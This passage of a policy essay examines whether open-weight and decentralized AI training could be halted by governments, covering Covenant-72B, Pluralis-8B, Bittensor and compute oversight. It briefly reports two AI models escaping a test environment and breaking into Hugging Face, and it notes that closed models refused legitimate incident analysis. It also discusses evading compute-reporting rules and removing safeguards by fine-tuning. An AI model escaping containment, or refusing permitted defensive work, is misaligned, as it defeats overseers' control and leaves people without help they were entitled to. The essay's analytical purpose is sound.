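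Matt Kriner, who runs a research institute on digital extremism, called the group "dormant" that month but thought the threat had only paused while the courts dealt with its leaders. Eleven months later, *A New Wave of Neo-Nazi Accelerationism is Rising* (2026), from the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, reported that new groups were recruiting, spreading propaganda on TikTok and forming international alliances. Police had made arrests in Poland and Ukraine. The new groups take inspiration from Atomwaffen Division, an older neo-Nazi organization whose propaganda Terrorgram had helped to spread, so they are not simply Terrorgram under another name. They are also not clearly leaderless, because some require recruits to commit a violent act before joining, and somebody has to decide who gets in.

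## The case that open AI development has no leadership to remove

Anwar al-Awlaki's followers kept his lectures after his death, but they could not ask a recording a new question. An open-weight AI model is much more useful to the people who have a copy. If the company that trained it goes bankrupt, they can still use it to write code or translate documents, and they can adapt it to tasks the company never considered. Several groups have also begun to train new models on computers that belong to many owners. If this works on a large enough scale, a government that wanted to stop open AI development would gain little by acting against any one developer, because people would keep using the existing models and others would keep making new ones.

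### Weights that nobody can recall

People can copy a model's weights like any other file, so a developer that has published them cannot delete every copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

People who use a closed model send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse a request, change the model or end the service. An open-weight model can run on the user's own hardware. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone that could keep using such a model during a cloud outage. The developer could not end the drone's access to the model either, because the model would be running on the drone itself.

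Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data. This costs far less than training a base model, and it can remove the developer's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that users sometimes weaken those safeguards by accident. By July 2025, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators first turned to two closed models from the AI company Anthropic. These models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The investigators made more progress with Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They didn't need Z.ai's help, and could have done the same work if Z.ai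 had already shut down.

A developer can try to keep some control through a licence, but it is hard to enforce against someone who already has the model file. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

This part of the case is very strong, but it covers only models that developers have already released. Old copies do not get better by themselves, and fine-tuning can improve an ageing base model only to a limited extent, so open development needs new base models to keep up with closed ones.

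### How many owners can train one model

Models are normally trained in a data centre because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. When many chips share the work, each processes different text, and they usually combine their adjustments after every step, using special cables that make this fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years.

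In decentralized training, the participants exchange results much less often and send much less data. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Every participant starts with the same model and some of the training text.
2. Each participant trains its own copy for 30 steps without contacting anyone.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
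4. It compresses the update and uploads it.
5. Everyone downloads the selected updates, averages them and subtracts the average from the starting weights. They now all have the same new model and can begin another round.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two participants' training moves it to 0.90 and 0.96. Their updates lower it by 0.10 and 0.04, an average of 0.07, so the new shared weight is 0.93.

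To compress an update, a participant sends only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096 weights. Each change takes 2 bits for its rough size and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at the usual 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. The participant saves what it left out and adds most of it to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring will eventually be large enough to send. Because participants also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400.

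Participants can leave because none of them has a part of the model that the others lack. If one disappears, the next average includes one fewer update. A newcomer downloads the current model and joins.

The method is less efficient than training in one place because copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what they learned. Epoch AI reports that with an earlier version of the technique, going from one participant to eight had the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

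### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI and its collaborators reported in March 2026 that they had trained a model with 72 billion parameters this way, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Unlike earlier projects, which had admitted only approved participants, this one was open to anyone with the right equipment. Participants were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres, so few hobbyists could have taken part. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 in each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

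Strangers might send useless updates or copy someone else's, so a program called a validator tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether an update helped more with the text assigned to its sender than with other text. If it didn't, the sender had probably not done the work. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that Covenant AI later left.

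Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 84.3% to Covenant-72B's 80.6%. Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison is not fully controlled because the models were trained on different data. Still, the results show that decentralized training can produce a working model of this size, though one only about as good as a conventionally trained model from three years earlier.

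Nobody chose the participants in advance, and the work was spread among many owners. But it had two hubs: the validator, which selected whose updates counted in each round, and storage from a single company, Cloudflare, through which the participants exchanged their updates.

### Pluralis-8B

The company Pluralis Research used much smaller computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) describes how it trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June. Most of the 330 contributed computers had consumer graphics cards, which do not have enough memory to train a whole model of this size, so Pluralis divided the model into seven consecutive stages and gave each computer one stage.

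Coordinating programs called trainers sent each piece of text through one computer at every stage, then sent the corrections back through the stages. Compression reduced this traffic about a hundredfold. Several computers worked on each stage at once, and every 20 steps they averaged 5% of their weights to keep their versions similar. The trainers gave more work to faster computers and skipped any that had stopped responding.

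Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting those who came back. Around two thirds of the way through, a large group left at once. The model's error rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. Replacements were plentiful, since 404 of the 612 would-be contributors who asked to join never got in. By Sparrow's rule, an ordinary contributor would be a very poor target because they are neither central nor hard to replace.

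The run used its chips about 63% as efficiently as a data centre would have. Its error stayed close to that of a comparison model Pluralis trained on a conventional cluster. But the comparison model used the same compression and its training ended before the halfway point, so it does not show how much the compression reduced quality.

Avraham and colleagues write of a "leaderless training loop", but acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed computers belonging to Pluralis. The run could survive the loss of almost any contributor, but it would have failed without Pluralis, which ran 44 computers, compared with about 61 from contributors at any one time. Only the company's computers handled the first and last stages or calculated the averages. A single service, the Authorizer, decided who could join and issued credentials that soon expired, so Pluralis could expel a contributor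 by declining to renew them.

### The distance to the largest models

Researchers often estimate the computation for a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 comes from the operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. The estimate is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, for Covenant-72B and about 2.6 × 10²² for Pluralis-8B. The Pluralis-8B estimate is a little less than the 3.1 × 10²² that Pluralis measured.

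By July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers seldom publish these figures, and larger runs may have taken place since. But a leading model does not necessarily need that much computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. A commenter points out that Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions.

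| Decentralized run | Estimated operations | Grok 4 used | A run of 10²⁶ would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6.0 × 10²² | 8,300 times as many | 1,700 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times as many | 210 times as many |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,400 times as many | 3,900 times as many |

INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters from the company Prime Intellect, was one of the largest earlier attempts.

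Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. But growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had about fifteen months earlier, which is roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, decentralized training would not close the gap. Two runs are limited evidence, but they give some reason to doubt that it will catch up as soon as the earlier trend suggests.

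Decentralized training has room to grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, reached a speed that could in theory deliver 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the equipment behind the cryptocurrency Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a model larger than Grok 4. However, volunteers' computers would be less efficient at AI training than the GPT-4 comparison implies, and people bought Bitcoin equipment to make money. Epoch AI thinks decentralized training is technically possible at the largest scale but unlikely to gather enough computers this decade.

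Anthropic's figure lowers the estimate of how much computation a decentralized group would need to train a leading model. backslashN worries that if 10²⁶ operations or fewer are enough, plans to control AI by monitoring the largest clusters will soon miss dangerous projects. That is possible, but a decentralized group would also need training methods as good as Anthropic's, and the company does not publish all of them.

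### The missing off-switch

A government could order the developer of a dangerous closed model to shut it down. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that decentralized AI could leave nobody to receive such an order, which they call the "no off-switch" problem. They describe a network in which computers coordinate directly with one another, check each other's work and replace any that fail. If people could both train and run a model on such a network, the authorities would have no obvious place to intervene. In 2025 no project had fully achieved this, though some companies were trying to.

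Some small experiments indicate how many participants an opponent would have to remove. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, simulated a network in which each computer trains only one block of a small model. The model was almost as good when 86% of updates arrived on time as when all of them did, but its quality fell sharply below about 60%. In its own tests, Pluralis found that training suffered once fewer than about 85% of computers took part in the averaging, but recovered when Pluralis removed the failing computers. An opponent would therefore have to remove many participants at once and keep removing their replacements, which would be much harder than targeting the validator or the Authorizer.

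Kryś and colleagues also give the main argument on the other side, which is that running large models for many users takes expensive, specialized hardware, mostly in large clusters. At 16 bits per weight, a model the size of Covenant-72B takes up 144 gigabytes. The smallest graphics cards that Pluralis accepted had 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take six of them. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would reduce this to 36 gigabytes, which a determined enthusiast could manage at home, but serving millions of people would take far more hardware. A government that cannot delete every copy may therefore still be able to limit how widely people use the model.

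Distributing the work might eventually weaken this argument too. Toth and Oprisa spread a model of up to 75.8 billion parameters across three computers connected by the public internet. But they tested the connections, not the quality of a model that size, and the computers had data-centre chips.

Large clusters are also easier to regulate than files. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that clusters use a lot of electricity, that governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and that the number of operations is a rough measure of what a model can do. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. It is less accurate when someone divides the training among several cloud providers, and nobody has tested it systematically against people trying to hide their training. Kryś and colleagues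 also warn that a developer could split a large run into pieces small enough to escape reporting rules.

Developers do not yet need to hide decentralized training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 21 times as many as Covenant-72B's. Developers who used as little computation as Covenant-72B would avoid the Act's extra obligations for such models, but their model would also be much less capable than those that worry regulators most.

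Pluralis's longer-term plan would even remove some of the protection that open weights provide. The company wants to train models whose weights nobody can extract from the network, so that contributors can share the income. Nobody could then keep a private copy, and the model would survive only while enough of the network kept running. A model that anyone can download doesn't depend on a network in this way, even if a single company trained it.

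### The open letter of July 2026 and Dario Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 surprised the American industry by coming close to the best American models. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than a hundred companies and other organizations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that Microsoft hosts on its website. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, as well as Prime Intellect and Nous Research, which train models over the internet.

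The letter warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Attackers can break into these models, and the models can go wrong in ways that outsiders cannot detect. With open weights, customers can keep control of their own data and are not locked into one provider. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people will find and fix a model's faults if more can examine it.

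A provider's control over a model can be both a single point of failure and an off-switch. A hospital that relies on a closed model has reason to fear that its provider will fail or withdraw the service, but a government dealing with a dangerous model would want the power to withdraw it. The letter presents the loss of control as an acceptable trade-off for reliability, while Kryś and colleagues worry about what happens when control is needed.

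Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls the company the most prominent holdout, and reports accusations that it wanted to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or terrorists.

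But Amodei thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones because developers can hardly monitor their use and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and for action against companies that train models on a competitor's outputs on an industrial scale. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might need little time, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute.

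Z.ai's models have provided evidence for both sides. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in when closed models would not. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its successor, GLM 5.3, had produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders could use it to find the same flaws, but they would still have to get the fixes to more than 200 million people before anyone attacked.

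Both sides also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models. But they agree that nobody can take back a released model, which makes the period before release unusually important. Until release, the weights belong to a developer that a government can identify, inspect and perhaps stop. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should have to demonstrate more safety before releasing more capable models openly. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and would therefore need China's cooperation. How much a government could achieve by acting before release depends on how many developers can afford to train a competitive base model.

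## The case that open AI depends on a few organizations

Many people adapt open-weight models, but few could afford to train a strong one from scratch. If most open development starts from the base models of a handful of companies, a government might weaken it by acting against those companies, even though they give no orders to the people who use their models. How much this would achieve depends on whether the government wants to cut off the supply of better models or stop people from using the ones they already have.

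### Whose models people download

Hugging Face is the best place to look for this dependence because most open developers share their models there. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's logs to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. For most purposes, it counts only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated programs keep fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had set it to download a small Meta model every time they tested it.

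Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for between 40% and 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out with open weights, and thousands of people began adapting it to particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top twenty went from about 20% of downloads to more than half. Companies of all sizes together supplied about 70% of downloads before 2022 and 37% in 2025.

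Concentration began to rise again in 2025. In the year to August, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together had about 14% of downloads, and China's share overtook that of the United States, 17.1% to 15.8%. Longpre and colleagues suspect a cycle in which a new technology lets many people in, and then the leaders of the next technology take over. They may be right, but the two developers' 14% is still far below the share three American companies once had.

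### Two ways to credit a download

These percentages depend on whether credit for a derivative model's downloads goes to the person who uploaded it or to the developer of the base model. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding the results, so that a monopoly scores 1 and a market of many tiny suppliers scores close to 0. Suppose four volunteers each upload a compressed version of one company's model, and each version gets a quarter of all downloads. The score is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, if the volunteers get the credit, and 1 if the company does.

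Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid. Their ranking of developers for the year to August 2025 evidently credits the uploader, because lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run well on ordinary computers, is first with 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%. Lmstudio-community and two similar groups together had more than 22%, but they would soon run short of new models to repackage if the base-model developers stopped releasing them. Counting by uploader is therefore a poor way to find out whom people in open development depend on, though it is a good way to find out how many take part.

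Downloads are still spread across many developers when they are credited to the base model's developer. Longpre and colleagues used that method for their chart of developers' shares over time, in which the developers outside the top twenty together pass 50%. Some of these may be repackagers, since Hugging Face's records often omit what a model came from. A more important reason for the spread is that a download of a tiny model counts as much as a download of a huge one. Half of the models people downloaded in 2025 had fewer than about 406 million parameters, and one person can train a useful image detector of that size. The figures therefore show that many people can make small models others want, but they are little evidence of how many can make a strong language model.

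### The descendants of one model

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which models came from which among the 1.86 million then on Hugging Face. One of their family trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, thirteen by compression and five by fine-tuning. The other 128 all descend from two of the five fine-tuned models.

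A line in such a tree means that someone made one model from another, and the two developers may never have communicated. IBM could not disable the derivatives by deleting the original. Some derivatives, called adapters, are small files of changes that need the base model to run, but any surviving copy of it would work. IBM also has limited control over what later developers do with its models. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation to the next, sometimes contrary to the terms of the original.

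IBM matters much more to future models than to existing ones, because nobody can make a derivative of the next Granite unless IBM trains and releases it.

By this measure Qwen was the most important base by the middle of 2025. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted more than 113,000 models built on it, compared with 27,000 on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek. DeepSeek had about twice Qwen's share of downloads, but its best-known models are very large, while Qwen comes in small sizes that people can afford to fine-tune. Qwen still dominated at the start of 2026, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, and few people had adopted models from newer Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot.

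Such a position can pass quickly from one model to another. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how many Chinese developers started by building on Llama. Within a few years, people were building on Qwen four times as often as on Llama. Llama was central but not hard to replace, so by Sparrow's rule it would have been a poor target. A company that trains strong models is harder to replace than any one model, but open development has so far had several such companies.

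### Chips, clouds and Hugging Face

The base-model developers depend on suppliers in turn, because nearly all large training runs, including Covenant-72B's, need advanced chips. The United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful chips since October 2022. It has also put Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, on the Entity List, which limits what American companies may sell to it. Z.ai still released GLM 5.3, which an American government institute called the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes a competitive open-weight model whose developer used no Nvidia hardware. Nvidia is clearly a hub, but losing access to it has delayed Chinese developers more than it has stopped them.

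Cloud companies matter more as models grow. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. Holding them would take 59 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, so hardly anyone will run the model at home. Most users have to rent computers or pay a company that runs the model for them. They therefore depend on a supplier as a closed model's customers do, but less so, because several companies can offer the same open model and a customer can move between them.

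Hugging Face is the most visible hub, but its power is limited. Linford (2026), in *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside*, reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public repositories on the site found five models that hid malware. Hugging Face disabled them, but people had already downloaded them 2,428 times, and the company could not delete those copies. If Hugging Face itself closed, developers could put their files elsewhere. They would lose the shared catalogue and its records of which models were built from which, and a great deal of software that fetches models from the site automatically would stop working until someone changed it. The disruption would be expensive and annoying, perhaps for months, but people could still train and share models.

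Open developers may also depend on their closed competitors. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on China, writes that federal investigators found major Chinese developers doing this to American models through fraudulent accounts. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) called the accusations unsubstantiated in September, before the committees reported. If the accusations are true, American companies could slow open development somewhat by detecting those accounts. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation rather than their own research.

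### Who still releases strong open weights

Meta did more than any other company to popularize open-weight language models, but on 8 April 2026 it launched its first closed model, Muse Spark. In August it promised to release the weights of a smaller related model, Muse Glimmer, but it had not done so by 3 September, when RedMonk reviewed the field. AI Central judged that Meta's departure did little harm to open development because other large developers were still releasing models.

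By then the largest and best open-weight models were nearly all Chinese. RedMonk named Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, and found few American exceptions, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling. OpenAI, Google and IBM have also released open weights, but mostly for smaller models. Chinese developers typically published their weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often took a hundred days or more, or never published them.

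Several developers were tightening their licences. Moonshot released K3 under a more restrictive licence than its predecessor, and Alibaba limited commercial use of Qwen 3.8-Max but released a much smaller version under a standard open-source licence. According to the House committees, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These terms matter to companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, but criminals would probably ignore them.

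The supply of strong open models depends on the commercial plans of a few companies and, to a considerable extent, on the policy of one government. Companies have no obvious reason to keep paying for models they give away. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk describes open weights as a tactic for companies that earn their money some other way. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Alibaba wants customers for its cloud. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such business, but China subsidizes its developers, partly through a national AI investment fund of about $8 billion.

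China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but that policy could change. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An order from Beijing could simultaneously stop most of the strongest open-weight developers from releasing their weights, a far greater effect than that of anything Washington has tried.

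### American companies and Chinese models

The committees' report, published on 20 November 2026, examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customized Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

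Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so spending figures leave out their reliance on these developers, which makes it hard to measure. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in early 2025 to 63% by August 2026. Longpre and colleagues declined to use OpenRouter's data because its users are unusual and it attracts people looking for models hard to get elsewhere. The growth is probably real, but 63% is much too high an estimate for American business as a whole.

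The committee chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American phone companies bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to find than a radio on a tower because people can rename it and build it into other products. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarizes their warning that removal could take years once such models have become established. DoorDash estimated that removing a single model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

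The comparison is weaker on who could cut the companies off. If Alibaba disappeared tomorrow, Airbnb's assistant would still answer its guests, because Airbnb runs its customized models on servers in the United States. Airbnb would miss out on the next Qwen model, but it could wait for a rival open model or pay for a closed one, and either would probably be good enough for customer support.

### The split between Covenant AI and Bittensor

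Decentralized training is supposed to end this reliance on a few companies, but the best-known project of this kind broke up over an accusation that one man controlled it. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a network that pays people in a cryptocurrency called TAO for contributing to AI projects. Bittensor has 128 subnets, which are separate projects with their own operators and tokens, and it divides newly issued TAO among them in payments called emissions. According to Gaspar's *State of Bittensor*, Covenant AI ran three of the fifteen most valuable subnets. One of them, Templar, produced Covenant-72B.

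According to the newsletter Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Investors were more excited, and the price of TAO rose 90% in March. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, attributes the rally to the model.

On 9 April 2026 Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his accusations against Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder. Three people, known as the triumvirate, managed changes to the network's software, but Dare said Steeves controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked. "It is decentralization theatre," Dare wrote. He also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by suspending its emissions, removing its power to moderate its own chat channels, shutting out its infrastructure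 and conspicuously selling tokens during their disputes.

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and was near $262 the next day, a drop of 22%. Covenant AI also sold all its subnet tokens, and Gaspar reports that the subnets' prices fell by as much as 40% almost instantly. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, in the Bittensor-friendly newsletter TAO Daily, puts the sale at $10 million. Dare, who had complained of one man's power over the network, cost its token holders a good deal of money by leaving.

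The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) describes Steeves's reply on 10 April. He said he could not suspend emissions and had no more privileges than any other TAO holder. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets were not running, which reduced their emissions as any sale would. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts he called honest criticism, and said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant.

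Steeves did not answer the main accusation, that he controlled the triumvirate. Gaspar writes that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations, but he dispelled at most the smaller ones, and Gaspar owns a data business that gains from interest in Bittensor. On the day of Dare's announcement, an anonymous website called Tao Papers claimed that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other two signatories had approved them within minutes. A lead programmer might propose most upgrades on any software project, but the quick approvals, if the claim is accurate, suggest that nobody was checking his work.

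The training effort survived. Within four days Steeves had rebuilt Templar's subnet under the name Teutonic and told its users that he had written the original Templar mechanism. Dare still held the key that made him the subnet's owner, so Steeves warned people not to buy its token until he and Dare had settled the matter. According to OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*, some people who had worked on Templar moved to OpenAgents, another project that trains models on scattered computers.

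Teutonic replaced shared training with a contest. Each participant downloads the current best model, called the "king", and tries to improve it using any method and any hardware. An evaluator tests the king and the challenger on the same passages of text. The challenger becomes king if its predictions are better by a set margin and the difference is too large to be luck. At launch, the king's owner received all of the subnet's emissions.

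The contest for a larger model ran from 2 June to 10 August. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, records 2,163 challenges, of which 203 succeeded. The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B and far fewer than the trillion Steeves had promised. It scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B. The page does not list the training data, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the contest.

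Any one challenger could do all their training in a single data centre, and the contest would work the same way. The contest spreads the search for improvements across challengers, but somebody still has to run the evaluator and choose the text it uses. Steeves is the first-named author of the technical report.

The episode is good evidence that a network of this kind can survive losing its most successful team. It is also fairly good evidence for Dare's complaint, since the network survived because Steeves stepped in. Bittensor has since begun to change its rules. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a governance upgrade called Conviction went live by late May. It grew out of Steeves's proposal to tie ownership of a subnet to how long its team commits its tokens. Steeves had also set a goal of replacing the triumvirate with a rotating group of subnet operators and validators by the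 end of 2026. Outsiders will not know how much the network depends on him until someone else has to deal with a crisis.

### Old models and new ones

A government could get many existing models out of ordinary commercial use. If the US government had adopted the ban on Chinese models that officials considered in July 2026, companies like Airbnb would presumably have obeyed it. Finding every derivative would have taken them time and money, and some would have missed a few. Cloud companies could also refuse to run the largest models, which would put Kimi K3 out of reach for most people even though copies of it would still exist.

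A ban would not stop criminals, as Amodei argued at the time. According to the House committees, the attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Stopping the supply of new models looks more feasible, because the strongest ones come from perhaps a dozen companies that have offices and staff and use a lot of electricity. The American and Chinese governments could each stop the developers in their own country. The United States has only indirect means against the Chinese developers, and its chip controls have not been enough, while China could not stop Nvidia or Thinking Machines. Acting together, the two governments could end most of the supply. Developers in other countries would remain, along with projects like Teutonic, which have so far produced much weaker models than the leading companies.

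The effect would also depend on when they acted. AI Central cites a June 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. RedMonk thinks open-weight models are already good enough for most work, and a company that needs a model to summarize support calls can use the same one for years. Someone trying to break into well-defended computers, or to keep up with the leading laboratories, would feel the loss of new releases much sooner.

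## How far the comparison between militants and AI developers holds

People have compared armed movements with open software for about twenty years, at first to explain the armed movements. John Robb, an American software executive who had worked in counter-terrorism for the Air Force, argued from 2004 that the insurgents in Iraq were organized like volunteer programmers, and that removing their leaders would therefore achieve very little. Governments have since tried to stop several pieces of software that nobody fully controlled, and had more success than Robb's argument would suggest, since it implies that programmers should be as hard to stop as insurgents.

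### John Robb's open-source insurgency

Robb took his model from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond. It contrasts software that a small group builds in private, like a cathedral, with software that anyone may help improve, as in a bazaar. Raymond's main example was Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds started and volunteers around the world developed. The blog post *Open Source Bazaar Model of Terrorism* (2004) quotes Robb applying Raymond's rules to guerrillas almost line by line. In Raymond's bazaar, many programmers look at a problem, one solves it, and the rest use the solution. Robb thought Iraq's armed groups learned from one another in the same way.

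In *The Open-Source War*, a New York Times article, Robb (2005) pointed out that the American military said it killed or captured 1,000 to 3,000 insurgents a month but estimated their total number at only 12,000 to 20,000. At 2,000 a month, none should have been left after ten months. He thought the insurgency probably survived because it was a network of small, autonomous groups, "virtually immune to attrition and decapitation". The columnist David Brooks later wrote in the same newspaper that decapitating such an insurgency was pointless, according to *David Brooks Writes of "Brave New War" and the Open Source Insurgency*.

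The arithmetic is weak evidence for this. Robb himself mentioned that the insurgency might be much larger than the military thought. An ordinary hierarchy can also survive heavy losses if it recruits fast enough. And a count of all captured fighters gives little information about the effect of removing leaders.

Robb also saw few divisions among the insurgents and predicted that the military would not split them politically. From late 2006, Sunni tribes and many former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, and the United States paid about 100,000 of them to help fight it. Robb was partly right about the remedy, because he had recommended using local militias, though he meant Shiite and Kurdish ones.

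Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine, called Robb's 2007 book, *Brave New War*, "a rather brilliant synthesis" in Small Wars Journal's *Global Guerrillas* (2007). *Insurgent Advantage*, which defended Robb, reported that other writers thought the book merely restated that guerrilla tactics work. *Money for old rope?* (Maria, 2010), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, granted that he might have sharp insights but complained of "tech-determinist hyperbole". The most useful criticism came from a reader of Small Wars Journal in 2011, who objected that people were applying the term to so many conflicts that it no longer helped anyone understand a particular one.

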